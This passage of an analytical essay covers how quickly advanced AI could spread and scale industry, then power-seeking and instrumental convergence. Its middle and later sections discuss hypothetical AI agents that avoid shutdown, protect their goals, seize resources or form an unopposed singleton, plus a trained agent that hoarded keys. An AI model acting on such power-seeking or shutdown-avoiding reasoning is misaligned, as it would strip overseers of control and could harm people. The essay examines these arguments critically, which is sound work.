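The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), divides AI's path from the laboratory to wide use into four parts. Invention produces new AI methods, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the social process through which use spreads, and it can require changes to firms, customs and laws. Each part has its own speed limit, so a sudden jump in invention doesn't produce an equally sudden jump in use.

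The main historical parallel in *AI as Normal Technology* is the electrification of factories. Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Owners who swapped a steam engine for one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came in the 1920s, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged their buildings and workers to suit. The essay also cites an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, although it was used in only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. In slides with the same title, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades".

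The forecast doesn't depend on AI staying weak. Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that social effects come from complicated interactions between technology and people, so nobody can predict them from the technology alone. For example, chatbot companions surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened.

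*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 LessWrong essay, replies to the argument that AI will spread slowly. It accepts that this argument may well be closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But it argues that the more important question is whether AI will eventually change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did, a change that slow diffusion would only postpone.

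A stronger reply is that electric motors couldn't redesign the factory around themselves. Electrification was slow in large part because it required skilled work, such as planning new buildings, retraining staff and finding out what went wrong, and an AI capable of skilled work could do some of this. Diffusion also involves millions of people deciding separately, whereas an organisation that already owns laboratories and factories can rearrange them without waiting for anyone else to adopt anything. So although Narayanan and Kapoor have good evidence about how soon AI will change the average hospital or law firm, it is much weaker evidence about how soon a single well-equipped agent could change something large.

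### How fast could industry copy itself?

Such an agent might start with factories that build more factories. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes three stages, in which AI first directs human workers, then robots replace them, and finally machines build things at the scale of molecules. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robot factories using today's physical technology could reproduce themselves about once a year. By comparison, the world economy takes 23 years to double at its usual growth of about 3% a year.

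Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure from data on American industry. He uses input-output tables, which record how much steel, electricity, transport and other inputs each industry buys from the others. As he explains in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, these tables can be used to estimate how quickly an economy could copy itself if labour were free. He estimates that it would double roughly every year, even with cautious assumptions and heavy regulation.

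In a simplified model, how quickly an economy can double its stock of buildings and machines depends on the ratio of their value to its yearly output. Suppose they are worth three years of output, 7% of them wear out each year, and the owners reinvest all the output. The stock then grows at a continuous rate of 1/3 − 0.07, or 26% a year, and doubles in 2.6 years. If the buildings and machines are worth only 1.3 years of output, the rate is 70% and the stock doubles in one year. Free labour could lower the ratio, since a machine that runs 168 hours a week instead of 40 makes about four times as much.

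Binder also argues that people in a fast-growing economy would want cheap, disposable infrastructure. Suppose one factory building lasts 50 years and another costs a quarter as much but lasts five. If the economy doubles every year, it will be 32 times larger when the cheaper building falls down, so replacing it will take a thirty-second of the share of the economy's effort that building it took. Durable buildings make sense for people who expect slow growth.

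Construction time is a bigger obstacle. Suppose an industry would double every year if new factories started work at once, but each factory takes two years to build. The factories opening today started construction two years ago, when the industry was smaller and could build fewer of them. The industry therefore doubles every two years instead. If construction took one year, the industry would double about every 1.6 years. Adding steel wouldn't shorten construction, though more intelligence might.

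Robot production is growing far more slowly than this. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that output doubles about every three years on average across all kinds of robot, and that it can't rise much above current trends until new factories open. Most parts are easy to get. The main exception is the high-precision reducer, a compact set of gears that lets a small, fast motor move a robot's joint slowly and accurately. The supply of reducers limits production of humanoid robots to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output, although Epoch AI expects that limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand.

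These figures imply that manufacturers now make about 17,000 humanoids a year. If output doubled every year, it would take 17 or 18 years to make as many robots as there are human workers, about 3.5 billion. At a constant 500,000 a year, it would take 7,000 years. Supporters of a fast explosion can reasonably reply that one robot working day and night could replace several people, that many jobs don't need a humanoid, and that carmakers, who build about 90 million vehicles a year, could convert some of their plants. In Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, people following spoken instructions from AI also substitute for the missing robots.

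The one-year estimate describes what an automated economy could do once it existed, and is less informative about how long the first one would take to build. Growth could also stop for reasons that input-output tables don't include, such as neighbours' opposition to a factory that doubles every year.

### Evidence from a laboratory and from software

Studies of today's AI systems help show which steps are slow. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether language models help beginners do physical laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Over the summer of 2025, the volunteers attempted a series of tasks resembling those involved in producing a virus in a laboratory.

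Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the main sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The language-model group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, though chance could explain that gap. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

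This fits the idea that hands-on skill, which is hard to get from a screen, was the bottleneck. But because only nine people finished, the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. It also can't show what happens when a newer model watches a beginner through a camera and corrects mistakes, or directs technicians or robots that already have the skill.

AI tools have not always sped up programming, even though it doesn't require waiting for cells to grow. In early 2025 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks on software they knew well and randomly allowed or banned AI tools for each task. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them 20% faster. When METR repeated the experiment with later tools, the results suggested a speed-up, but METR considered the new estimate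 unreliable because many programmers would no longer do tasks without AI.

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. As a rough interpretation using Amdahl's formula, making coding 2.8 times as fast while nothing else changed would raise releases by 30% if coding had been about 36% of the work behind each one. The rest would be deciding what to build, checking it and fixing it. The lack of a matching rise in downloads suggests another bottleneck after release, since users have limited attention for new software.

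The interpretation is rough because more code doesn't always mean faster work, and some of the extra code may be of little use. The figures also don't show that the gap is permanent. An AI that could test, review and release software reliably would speed up the other 64% too, and the slow step would move again, perhaps to the users.

### Power, memory and data centres

AI developers also face bottlenecks, but Genewein and colleagues estimate that *effective compute*, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the software, grows about tenfold each year. Better hardware contributes a factor of 1.5, higher spending 2.5 and better algorithms 3. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion.

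Spending can't grow 2.5-fold every year for ten years. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned capital spending of $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025. Multiplying $725 billion by 2.5 every year for a decade gives about sixty times the present annual output of the world economy. Genewein and colleagues consider the case in which spending stops growing. Better hardware and algorithms would still cut the cost of a fixed piece of AI work by at least a factor of four each year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1,000 in ten years.

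Companies can also raise money more easily than they can get electricity. According to the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025), data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and are projected to use about 945 by 2030. A company can build a data centre in two or three years, but a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies, and waiting times for transformers and cables had doubled in three years. The agency estimated that these delays put about a fifth of planned data-centre projects at risk.

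A single AI data center can now draw about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (2026) lists Colossus 2 as the largest in operation in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. Some developers avoid waiting for a grid connection by burning gas on site, but they then have to wait for gas turbines. In late 2025 GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, expected to end the year with about 80 gigawatts of orders and reservations, or about four years of production at the 20 gigawatts a year it planned to reach.

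Memory chips are scarce too. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which stacks chips so that data can move in and out quickly. It takes about three times as much silicon wafer per bit as ordinary memory, so producing more of it leaves less for phones and laptops. In December 2025 the American manufacturer Micron told investors that it couldn't meet demand and expected shortages to last beyond 2026. It planned to produce the first wafers at a new plant in Idaho in mid-2027, but a plant in New York wouldn't add supply until about 2030.

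High prices encourage ways round these shortages, such as smaller models that need less memory. Better algorithms are probably the quickest way, because a developer can install them on existing machines overnight. But a threefold yearly improvement in software can't be used to pour a foundation or wind a transformer, so the cheaper thinking becomes, the more the pace depends on equipment with a delivery date. (Its scarcity also gives governments a possible means of control.)

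### From scarce materials to waste heat

Over longer periods, people can overcome most shortages of materials by using more energy. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, argues that extreme technology would merge the limits on resources into a single limit on energy, since people can recover even widely scattered minerals with enough energy. Binder agrees that scarce raw materials do not set a hard limit on growth.

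A civilisation with abundant energy would never run out of copper, because it could extract the metal from ordinary rock. Miners typically dig ore containing around 0.6% copper, while ordinary rock contains about 0.006%. To get a tonne of copper from ordinary rock, they would have to crush and grind about 17,000 tonnes of it, which takes 330 megawatt-hours at 20 kilowatt-hours per tonne of rock. Crushing and grinding enough rock to supply the 23 million tonnes of copper that the world mines each year would take about 4% of all the energy humanity uses. Separating the copper would add a lot more, so nobody would do this today.

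Pueyo also points out that waste heat limits the use of even abundant energy. Fusion would remove the fuel shortage and the carbon dioxide emissions but would still produce waste heat, as would solar power beamed down from space. Pueyo expects superintelligence to loosen the limits on growth at first, but warns that faster growth could soon use up the gain.

Humanity's energy use releases 20 terawatts of heat. Spread over the Earth's 510 trillion square metres, that is 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with about 240 watts per square metre of absorbed sunlight. At 100 times present use, the heat would be 3.9 watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air has the same effect on the Earth's energy balance, and the IPCC's central estimate is that this eventually warms the planet by about 3°C. At 6,100 times present use, human heat would equal absorbed sunlight. The Earth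 would then have to radiate twice as much energy, so its temperature in kelvins would have to be 2^(1/4), or 1.19, times as high. That would put the average surface temperature near 70°C before any feedbacks.

| Growth in energy use | Years to 100 times present use (about 3°C of extra warming) | Years to 6,100 times (heat equal to sunlight) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 233 | 440 |
| 10% a year | 48 | 91 |
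| Doubling every three years | 20 | 38 |
| Doubling every year | 7 | 13 |

The oceans would delay the warming by some decades, which matters a good deal in the bottom row. If industry learned to make everything with a tenth of the energy, an economy that doubled every year would reach the same energy use only a little over three years later.

There are ways round this limit as well. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. Panels of 20% efficiency covering a tenth of the world's land would supply about 550 terawatts, which is 27 times present use and enough for nearly five doublings. Reflecting an extra 1.6% of the sunlight that the Earth now absorbs would cancel the heat from 100 times present use. Industry could also move into space, where its waste heat would not warm the Earth. Pueyo notes that an economy could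 keep growing in money terms without using more energy, for example through online services.

If industry stays on Earth and keeps using more energy, the heat it releases will eventually stop its growth. How hot the planet gets before then depends partly on who runs the industry. People who need crops and coastlines would have reason to stop at a few degrees of warming, but factory machinery can work at 70°C, so operators without those needs could let growth continue for longer.

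## Would powerful agents with different goals bring about different outcomes?

Who runs a powerful industry matters only if different operators would run it differently, and perhaps capable agents don't differ. If every village with strong pumps came to want its river at 12 marks, a change of council would not change the river's level, and a forecaster could predict that level just from knowing the pumps were strong. Goals would also explain little if agents wanted different things but all behaved the same way.

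### Can any goal go with any level of intelligence?

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. He called this the *orthogonality thesis*. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent could use this skill to cure diseases, or to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

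Bostrom qualifies the thesis. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. A mind that badly wanted to be stupid, and could alter itself, might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also about what is possible, and he doesn't claim it would be easy to give a highly intelligent machine whatever goal one liked.

One objection to Bostrom's thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover moral truths and act on them. David Hume held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. If he was right, learning a moral truth would not change an agent that had no desire to be moral. But the thesis doesn't depend on Hume, because even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or might plan brilliantly without ever forming them. Bostrom borrows an example from Derek Parfit of a man who cares about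 all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays, and who would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. This preference may be irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning how to satisfy it.

The thesis is convincing as a claim about possibility, but a forecaster also needs to know what existing agents want. A village could want its river at 200 marks, though probably none does. Values can explain why outcomes differ only if the agents that actually exist want different things.

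*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that completely separating intelligence from values is unrealistic, because intelligence evolved to help organisms survive, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs. Bostrom would accept much of this for evolved creatures. He expects an intelligent alien to care about things like food, injury and perhaps its offspring, but thinks a machine need not care about any of them. Agents with the same evolutionary origin can also disagree a great deal, as the barge owners and the farmers do.

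### Would a very intelligent agent become ethical?

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, gives a more detailed argument that intelligent agents might come to agree. It starts from how hard it is to state a goal. If someone tells a machine to make as many paperclips as possible, it is unclear whether staples count, or whether a clip counts if it is 20 nanometres long or if there is no paper left for it to hold. Nobody can settle every such question in advance, so the machine has to work out for itself what its goal is.

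Petersen argues that a machine could learn a final goal by correcting it for coherence, meaning how well the machine's goals and beliefs fit together. Learning a final goal is otherwise hard to explain. If a machine corrects the goal by some standard, then meeting that standard seems to have been its real goal all along, and if it has no standard, the change is arbitrary. Petersen thinks coherence avoids this problem because it is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself.

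Coherence includes cooperating with one's future self, so a coherent agent would not need to force itself to carry out its own plans. Petersen uses an example from the philosopher Sharon Street, in which a woman called Hortense doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. But she knows she will want to cancel when the day comes, so she has to hire thugs to drag her there.

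Petersen argues that a machine that can copy itself cannot sharply distinguish a future self from a descendant, so it has to treat its descendants' goals as continuous with its own. He extends this backwards to the machine's designers, and from them to everyone else, because their goals are not sharply separate either. To work out its own goal, the machine would have to find the best fit among everybody's goals, which he considers very close to ethical reasoning.

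Petersen gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical. His argument doesn't cover machines with goals simple enough to write out in full, such as making clips of an exact alloy, shape and size. He also recognises that coherence alone may not be enough, since the philosopher Allan Gibbard points out that a Caligula who wanted as much suffering as possible could be perfectly coherent. The argument's weakest step is probably the one back to the designers. A machine that wants to carry out its designers' wishes has reason to find out what they meant, but the question at issue is whether it would want to carry them out.

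Even if Petersen is right, values would still affect outcomes. A machine that managed the river by balancing everyone's goals would keep the water higher in a valley full of barge owners than in a valley full of farmers. A forecaster would have to study the residents instead of the machine to predict the river's level.

### Do goals survive a better understanding of the world?

The physicist Max Tegmark (2014) doubts that an agent's goals would stay fixed as it learned more. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, he imagines a machine whose task is to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. At first it encourages compassion and church attendance. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of people and discovers that there are no souls, so its goal no longer refers to anything.

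Bostrom argues that agents usually have a reason to protect their final goals, because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its future self still wants it. Tegmark is not convinced, since people often change their goals as they grow wiser. He also points out that people use contraceptives even though they understand that evolution shaped their desires in ways that spread their genes. This example also counts against Petersen's appeal to the designers, because an agent can know what produced its goals without feeling loyal to it.

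Tegmark worries more generally that goals for the whole future are hard to define precisely. A well-defined one would specify how every particle should be arranged at the end of time, but there may be no end of time, and most arrangements don't last. Some quantities can probably be defined in terms of particles, such as entropy, total computing capacity, or the fraction of matter that consists of *E. coli* bacteria. But Tegmark knows of no goal for the universe that seems both definable and desirable.

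This standard is stricter than most agents need. Villagers can't say exactly which water molecules belong to the river, but they can still keep it at 20 marks. A vague goal is enough for an agent that meets only clear cases, but more capable agents meet more unclear ones. A factory that bends wire never has to decide whether a 20-nanometre clip counts, but a machine that builds things atom by atom does. As capability grows, the outcome depends more on how an agent extends its goal to cases nobody had considered.

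Tegmark's argument therefore suggests that an agent's original goal may be a poor guide to what it eventually does, but it gives no reason to think that all agents would end up with the same goal. Even the precise goals on his list conflict, since the same matter can't be both bacteria and computers.

### Why different goals call for the same means

Agents that want different things may still do many of the same things. The barge owners and the farmers disagree about the river, but both would benefit from pumps, electricity and a good weather forecast. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means. Stephen Omohundro wrote two early papers on the idea in 2008, and Bostrom developed it, discussing means such as survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

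Even a modest goal can give an agent a use for a lot of resources. An agent that wants only 32 paperclips could keep checking that it had made 32, as long as nothing else would serve its goal better. An agent that cares only about its home planet could gather material from other stars to build defences around the planet.

Bostrom attaches conditions to this. Expansion is worthwhile only if it takes little effort with the available technology, and rivals may already have claimed the resources. An agent with reliable advisers may gain little from becoming cleverer. An agent might even change its own goals, for example to convince others that it will keep a bargain.

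### Counting goals on a small tree

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of the claim for a standard model in which an agent moves step by step among a finite number of states, each of which gives it some reward.

A small example shows how the proof works. An agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, it ends up in state A permanently. If it goes right, it reaches a junction, from which it can go to B, C or D and stay there. The agent always makes the best choice for its own goal, and it cares only about where it ends up.

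Suppose the four end states are worth 10, 7, 4 and 1 to the agent, in some order. There are 24 ways to assign these numbers. In six of them, A is worth 10 and the agent goes left. In the other 18, B, C or D is worth 10 and the agent goes right. So the larger branch is better for three-quarters of the possible goals.

The particular values don't matter, as long as one is higher than the rest. If A has the highest value, swapping it with B's, C's or D's makes the right branch better. Each assignment that favours going left therefore yields three that favour going right, and no two left-favouring assignments yield the same one.

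Turner and colleagues define *power* as the average, over the goals an agent might have, of the best it could do from its current position onwards. If the value of each end state is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, going left gives the agent a power of 1/2, and going right gives it 3/4, the average value of the best of three. (Unlike empowerment, this measures how well an agent could achieve its goals, not how many results it could tell apart.)

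The general theorem applies when, after some relabelling of states, every course of events available in the smaller branch is also available in the larger. If no other first move leads into either branch, then whatever the initial rewards, at least as many ways of shuffling them among the states favour the larger branch as favour the smaller. In many such models, a switched-off machine stays in a single state, like A, while a running machine can reach many others, so most ways of assigning rewards favour staying on.

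The theorem concerns agents that choose perfectly. "Most" refers to a count of possible goals, so it doesn't measure how likely anyone is to build an agent with one of those goals.

The choice that gives more power doesn't always suit more goals. Suppose a traveller can go straight to either of two junctions. The first leads to state X or to the second junction, and the second leads to Y or Z. The first junction gives more power (3/4 compared with 2/3) because all three end states are available from it. But a traveller who wants Y or Z and prefers to arrive sooner doesn't need to keep X available and goes straight to the second junction, so the first is the better choice for only a third of goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a counterexample with the same figures and describes power-seeking in such cases as a detour.

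### What the theorems leave out

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts the mathematics but disputes what people infer from it. He examines the argument that advanced AI would seek so much power that humanity would permanently lose control of its future. To establish this, one must show both that power is useful for many goals and that agents would pursue it to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

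His most interesting objection is about how the theorems count states. He imagines replacing a machine's single switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the machine can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there.

Dividing A into nine slightly different states has the same effect in the small tree. The left branch then contains nine of the 12 end states, so three-quarters of the assignments favour going left, although the agent's situation has hardly changed. If the agent regards the nine states as practically the same, it will value them similarly, and counting them won't predict what it does. If counting does predict its behaviour, engineers could make a machine harmless by giving it a Dreamland.

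Counting possible goals also leaves out how agents come to have their goals. A passer-by could help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values of these four acts make an act other than helping the most valuable, but that doesn't make a decent person likely to hurt her. The theorems don't address whether developers can reliably build machines with decent values.

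Thorstad also objects that the machines in these models are wise enough to overpower humanity but too simple to appreciate the reasons against it. This objection is less persuasive if the orthogonality thesis is true, because a machine could understand those reasons and not care about them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) describes asking the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what a much more capable agent would do with a real opportunity.

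### When is power worth pursuing?

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) avoids some of these problems by using a more general model. He considers an agent that maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the possible results. An observer knows nothing about its goals except that it isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He defines an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the outcomes.

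If one choice leaves open every outcome that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to take it. If a choice widens the range of outcomes in every direction, as extra money or energy might, the agent is almost certain to take it. Survival usually widens the range, because an agent that survives can still do nothing and so bring about whatever would have happened without it. Free information never narrows the range, because the agent can ignore it.

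But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and the agent chooses between two situations. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The table shows the agent's chance of getting an outcome it likes.

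| The agent's goal | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome three times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes are good and one is bad | 100% | 92% |
| One outcome is good and nine are bad | 11% | 25% |

An agent that would be satisfied with many different outcomes seeks power to protect itself from disaster, while an agent that values only one outcome seeks power to make that outcome more likely. An observer who doesn't know an agent's goal can't tell which kind of power it will seek.

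This problem disappears for an agent that could get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other situation is better for any goal, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of such power than about agents in a world like the present one, where seeking power is usually risky and gets in the way of other things they might want, such as a quiet life. Even an agent that could get absolute power might not try if the attempt required large sacrifices and its prospects were already good.

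Tarsney also notes that one agent's power doesn't always come at another's expense. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with whatever anyone else suggested, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Power becomes scarce when agents want different things and won't defer to each other.

### Alike at first, different later

Agents with different goals can behave similarly while they are gaining power and very differently once they use it. In the small tree, suppose an observer knows the agent will choose well but has no idea what it wants, so each end state is equally likely to be its favourite. The left branch has one end state, and the table varies the number on the right.

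| End states on the right | Chance that the agent goes right | Chance of guessing where it ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% |
| 99 | 99% | 1% |

Extra options make the agent's first move easier to predict but its final state harder to predict. Similarly, while the village is still buying pumps, an observer might not be able to tell from its orders for cement and cable whether barge owners or farmers run the council. Once the pumps are running, it will be obvious from the level of the river.

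The effects of gathering resources can also depend on an agent's goals. In 2015 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares modelled an agent that allocates resources among the regions of a universe. As Thorstad explains, they showed that the agent will strip the resources from a region it doesn't care about whenever it can gain by using them elsewhere. It will do the same to a region it does care about if the gain is large enough. But Thorstad replies that designers could make the agent care most about the region where people live, and it would then bring resources there from other regions.

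For outsiders, though, the gathering of resources may be the outcome that matters most. Bostrom expects that a superintelligent *singleton*, a single decision-making agency with no rival able to oppose it, would send out self-copying probes and turn more and more of space into infrastructure, whichever of a very wide range of goals it had. From a distant galaxy, infrastructure for calculating pi might look much like infrastructure for making paperclips, since both could dim the stars and give off waste heat. The difference would also matter little to people whose planet was used as raw material, though whether the agent valued people would matter to them a great deal.

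### What can an observer predict from capability alone?

A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can confidently predict who will win, but not the grandmaster's moves, since anyone who could reliably predict those would play just as well. Similarly, Bostrom thinks we could predict that a superintelligent agent would pursue certain means, but not the specific actions it would take, which might exploit undiscovered physics.

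Predicting whether a chess grandmaster will win requires knowing what the grandmaster wants as well as how skilled they are. A grandmaster playing a nervous child might prefer to lose, and could easily do so. In chess problems called selfmates, White has to force an unwilling Black to checkmate White. Forcing this usually takes powerful pieces, just as winning does. Someone who knew only that a player was very skilled could guess that the player would want powerful pieces, but not which king would be checkmated.

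An observer who knows only how capable an agent is can therefore predict what it could bring about, and something about how it is likely to begin. It will probably avoid being destroyed and collect resources that are easy to get. Even these predictions may be too strong. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who found that if one assumes little about an agent's designers, one can predict only that it will tend to keep its options open, preserve its present goals and leave less of the future to chance. Gallow also argues that taking power away from humans could close off options, since it might leave fewer agents to interact with.

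To predict what an agent will do with its power, an observer needs evidence about its goals. Bostrom suggests looking at what its designers intended, if they were skilled enough to achieve it. If the agent is a machine copied from a human brain, he suggests looking at what that person wanted. (Competition may also favour some goals over others.) But designers' intentions can be misleading. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys, which came to value collecting keys as well. In a setting with plenty of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests. An observer would not have predicted this from the designers' intentions or the agent's skill at opening chests.

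## Do rivals and competition take over the limiting role of nature?

Knowing exactly what a capable agent wants isn't enough to predict what it will get, because another capable agent may want something else. Bostrom describes a plastic world, in which technology can reshape almost anything, but he makes two exceptions, and both involve other agents. The first is *positional goods*, whose worth depends on having more of them than others have, such as first place in a contest. If ten villages each want the tallest tower in the valley, at least nine will be disappointed, no matter how good their technology is. The second is control over people. If a ruler wants someone's loyalty and that person would rather withhold it, they can't both get what they want.

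### Pumps against pumps

Rivals can also keep each other from getting things that nature would allow. Suppose the village wants its river at 20 marks, but a town upstream wants it at 4. Each can shift the level by up to its pumping capacity and pumps as hard as it needs to. Without pumping, the river would again stand at 10 marks in a dry year and 14 in a wet one.

| Village's capacity | Town's capacity | Dry year | Wet year | Effect of the weather |
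|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| 26 | 20 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| 30 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

With no opponent, the village gets its 20 marks in either year. Once the town has equal pumps, the river stands where it would if nobody owned a pump, and the weather matters as much as it did when people had only buckets. Multiplying both capacities by 50 changes nothing, because only the gap between them affects the river. The village's goals still have some effect, since if the farmers took over its council, both places would want 4 marks and get them. But rainfall determines the river's height as long as the two sides disagree and are evenly matched.

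Both sides would be better off if both switched off their pumps, because the river would stay at the same height and neither would have to pay for power. In a 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith uses the term "negative-sum" for contests like this, including arms races, which leave everyone worse off than some available alternative. He is optimistic that capable agents could avoid many such contests by making agreements.

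### Growth against an expanding frontier

Agents that had resolved their conflicts could still run short of space. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025) that Bostrom gives too little weight to the exceptions he himself allows. Evolutionary competition requires only that some lineages reproduce faster than others and that they pass on the traits responsible. An AI that could copy itself and bind its descendants to a stable design would start such a lineage. Agents with no interest in reproducing would then have to compete for resources with a growing population. Someone who wanted to turn a mountain into candy, for example, might have to compete for it with ten thousand other superintelligences.

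Moving into space would only postpone the shortage. A population that doubles at a fixed rate grows exponentially, but the volume of a sphere that expands at the speed of light grows only with the cube of time. Suppose a population already uses all the resources of one solar system and doubles every 100 years. After *t* years it needs 2^(*t*/100) solar systems. Sandberg (2018) uses a density of 0.004 solar systems per cubic light year in *Space races*, a study of how quickly civilisations could settle the universe. At that density, a sphere with a radius of *t* light years contains about 0.0168*t*³ solar systems.

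| Years from now | Solar systems within reach at light speed | Solar systems the population needs |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.1 million | 32 |
| 1,000 | 17 million | 1,024 |
| 2,000 | 134 million | 1 million |
| 2,850 | 388 million | 380 million |
| 3,000 | 452 million | 1.1 billion |
| 4,000 | 1.1 billion | 1.1 trillion |

For the first two thousand years, space seems almost unlimited. The population's needs exceed the supply soon after year 2,850, and by year 4,000 they are about a thousand times what it can reach. The calculation overstates the supply, because nobody can travel at the speed of light and the galaxy is a fairly thin disc, so much of the sphere would be nearly empty. If everyone lived on a thousandth of the resources, the shortage would begin at about year 4,000 instead.

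The sphere's yearly growth rate is 3/*t*, which is 0.3% after 1,000 years and 0.03% after 10,000. A population can keep the same resources per head only if its growth slows in the same way. The supply of stars is also finite. Sandberg puts the number in the reachable universe at about 10²², and a population that doubled every century would need all of them in about 7,300 years.

This shows that growth at a fixed rate has to stop, but not that life will be crowded when it does. People might choose to have fewer descendants, as they already do in many wealthy countries. Schwitzgebel replies that the decline could be temporary, and that a single lineage that kept growing would restart the race. He is right if that lineage can take what others already have. But if owners can defend their territory, a lineage that keeps doubling will crowd only its own members, and the mountain's owner can still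 make candy. So whether everyone faces scarcity depends on both how fast agents multiply and how easily they can seize resources from each other.

Schwitzgebel doesn't assume that the competition would be hostile, since evolution often rewards cooperation. He also sees an advantage in competition, because it would give people plenty of difficult and important things to do, which Bostrom worries they would lack in a plastic world.

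### How competition can select values

Rivals can limit an agent by opposing it, but competition can also determine which agents exist and what they want. The economist Robin Hanson studied this in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), which models interstellar colonization. Colonists reach a star, use its resources to build more ships, which Hanson calls seeds, and send them to other stars. He assumes that colonists have or can develop different values, that they make their own decisions, and that nobody enforces property rights over empty stars, so whoever arrives first gets them.

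The outcome at the front of colonization depends on how many successors each colony has, which is the number of seeds it can launch divided by the number needed for one to survive. Suppose colonists usually wait until they can launch 1,000 seeds, and one seed in 500 survives the trip. Each colony then has two successors. A colony that launches only 500 seeds has one successor, which is enough to continue its line, and it can leave sooner. After enough generations, the front consists of lines that left early, far ahead of those that waited.

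The same reasoning applies to anything else that slows colonists down. Hanson concludes that the leading edge will settle at the highest average speed colonists can sustain, at which each colony leaves only one successor on average. Colonists with many different values may set out, but those who stop to build concert halls will fall behind. *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) describes the remaining frontier colonists as poor despite having the best possible technology. They spend little on luxuries and don't care what happens to a star system once their seeds have left. The values that spread fastest therefore determine what happens at the frontier, whether or not anyone wanted that result.

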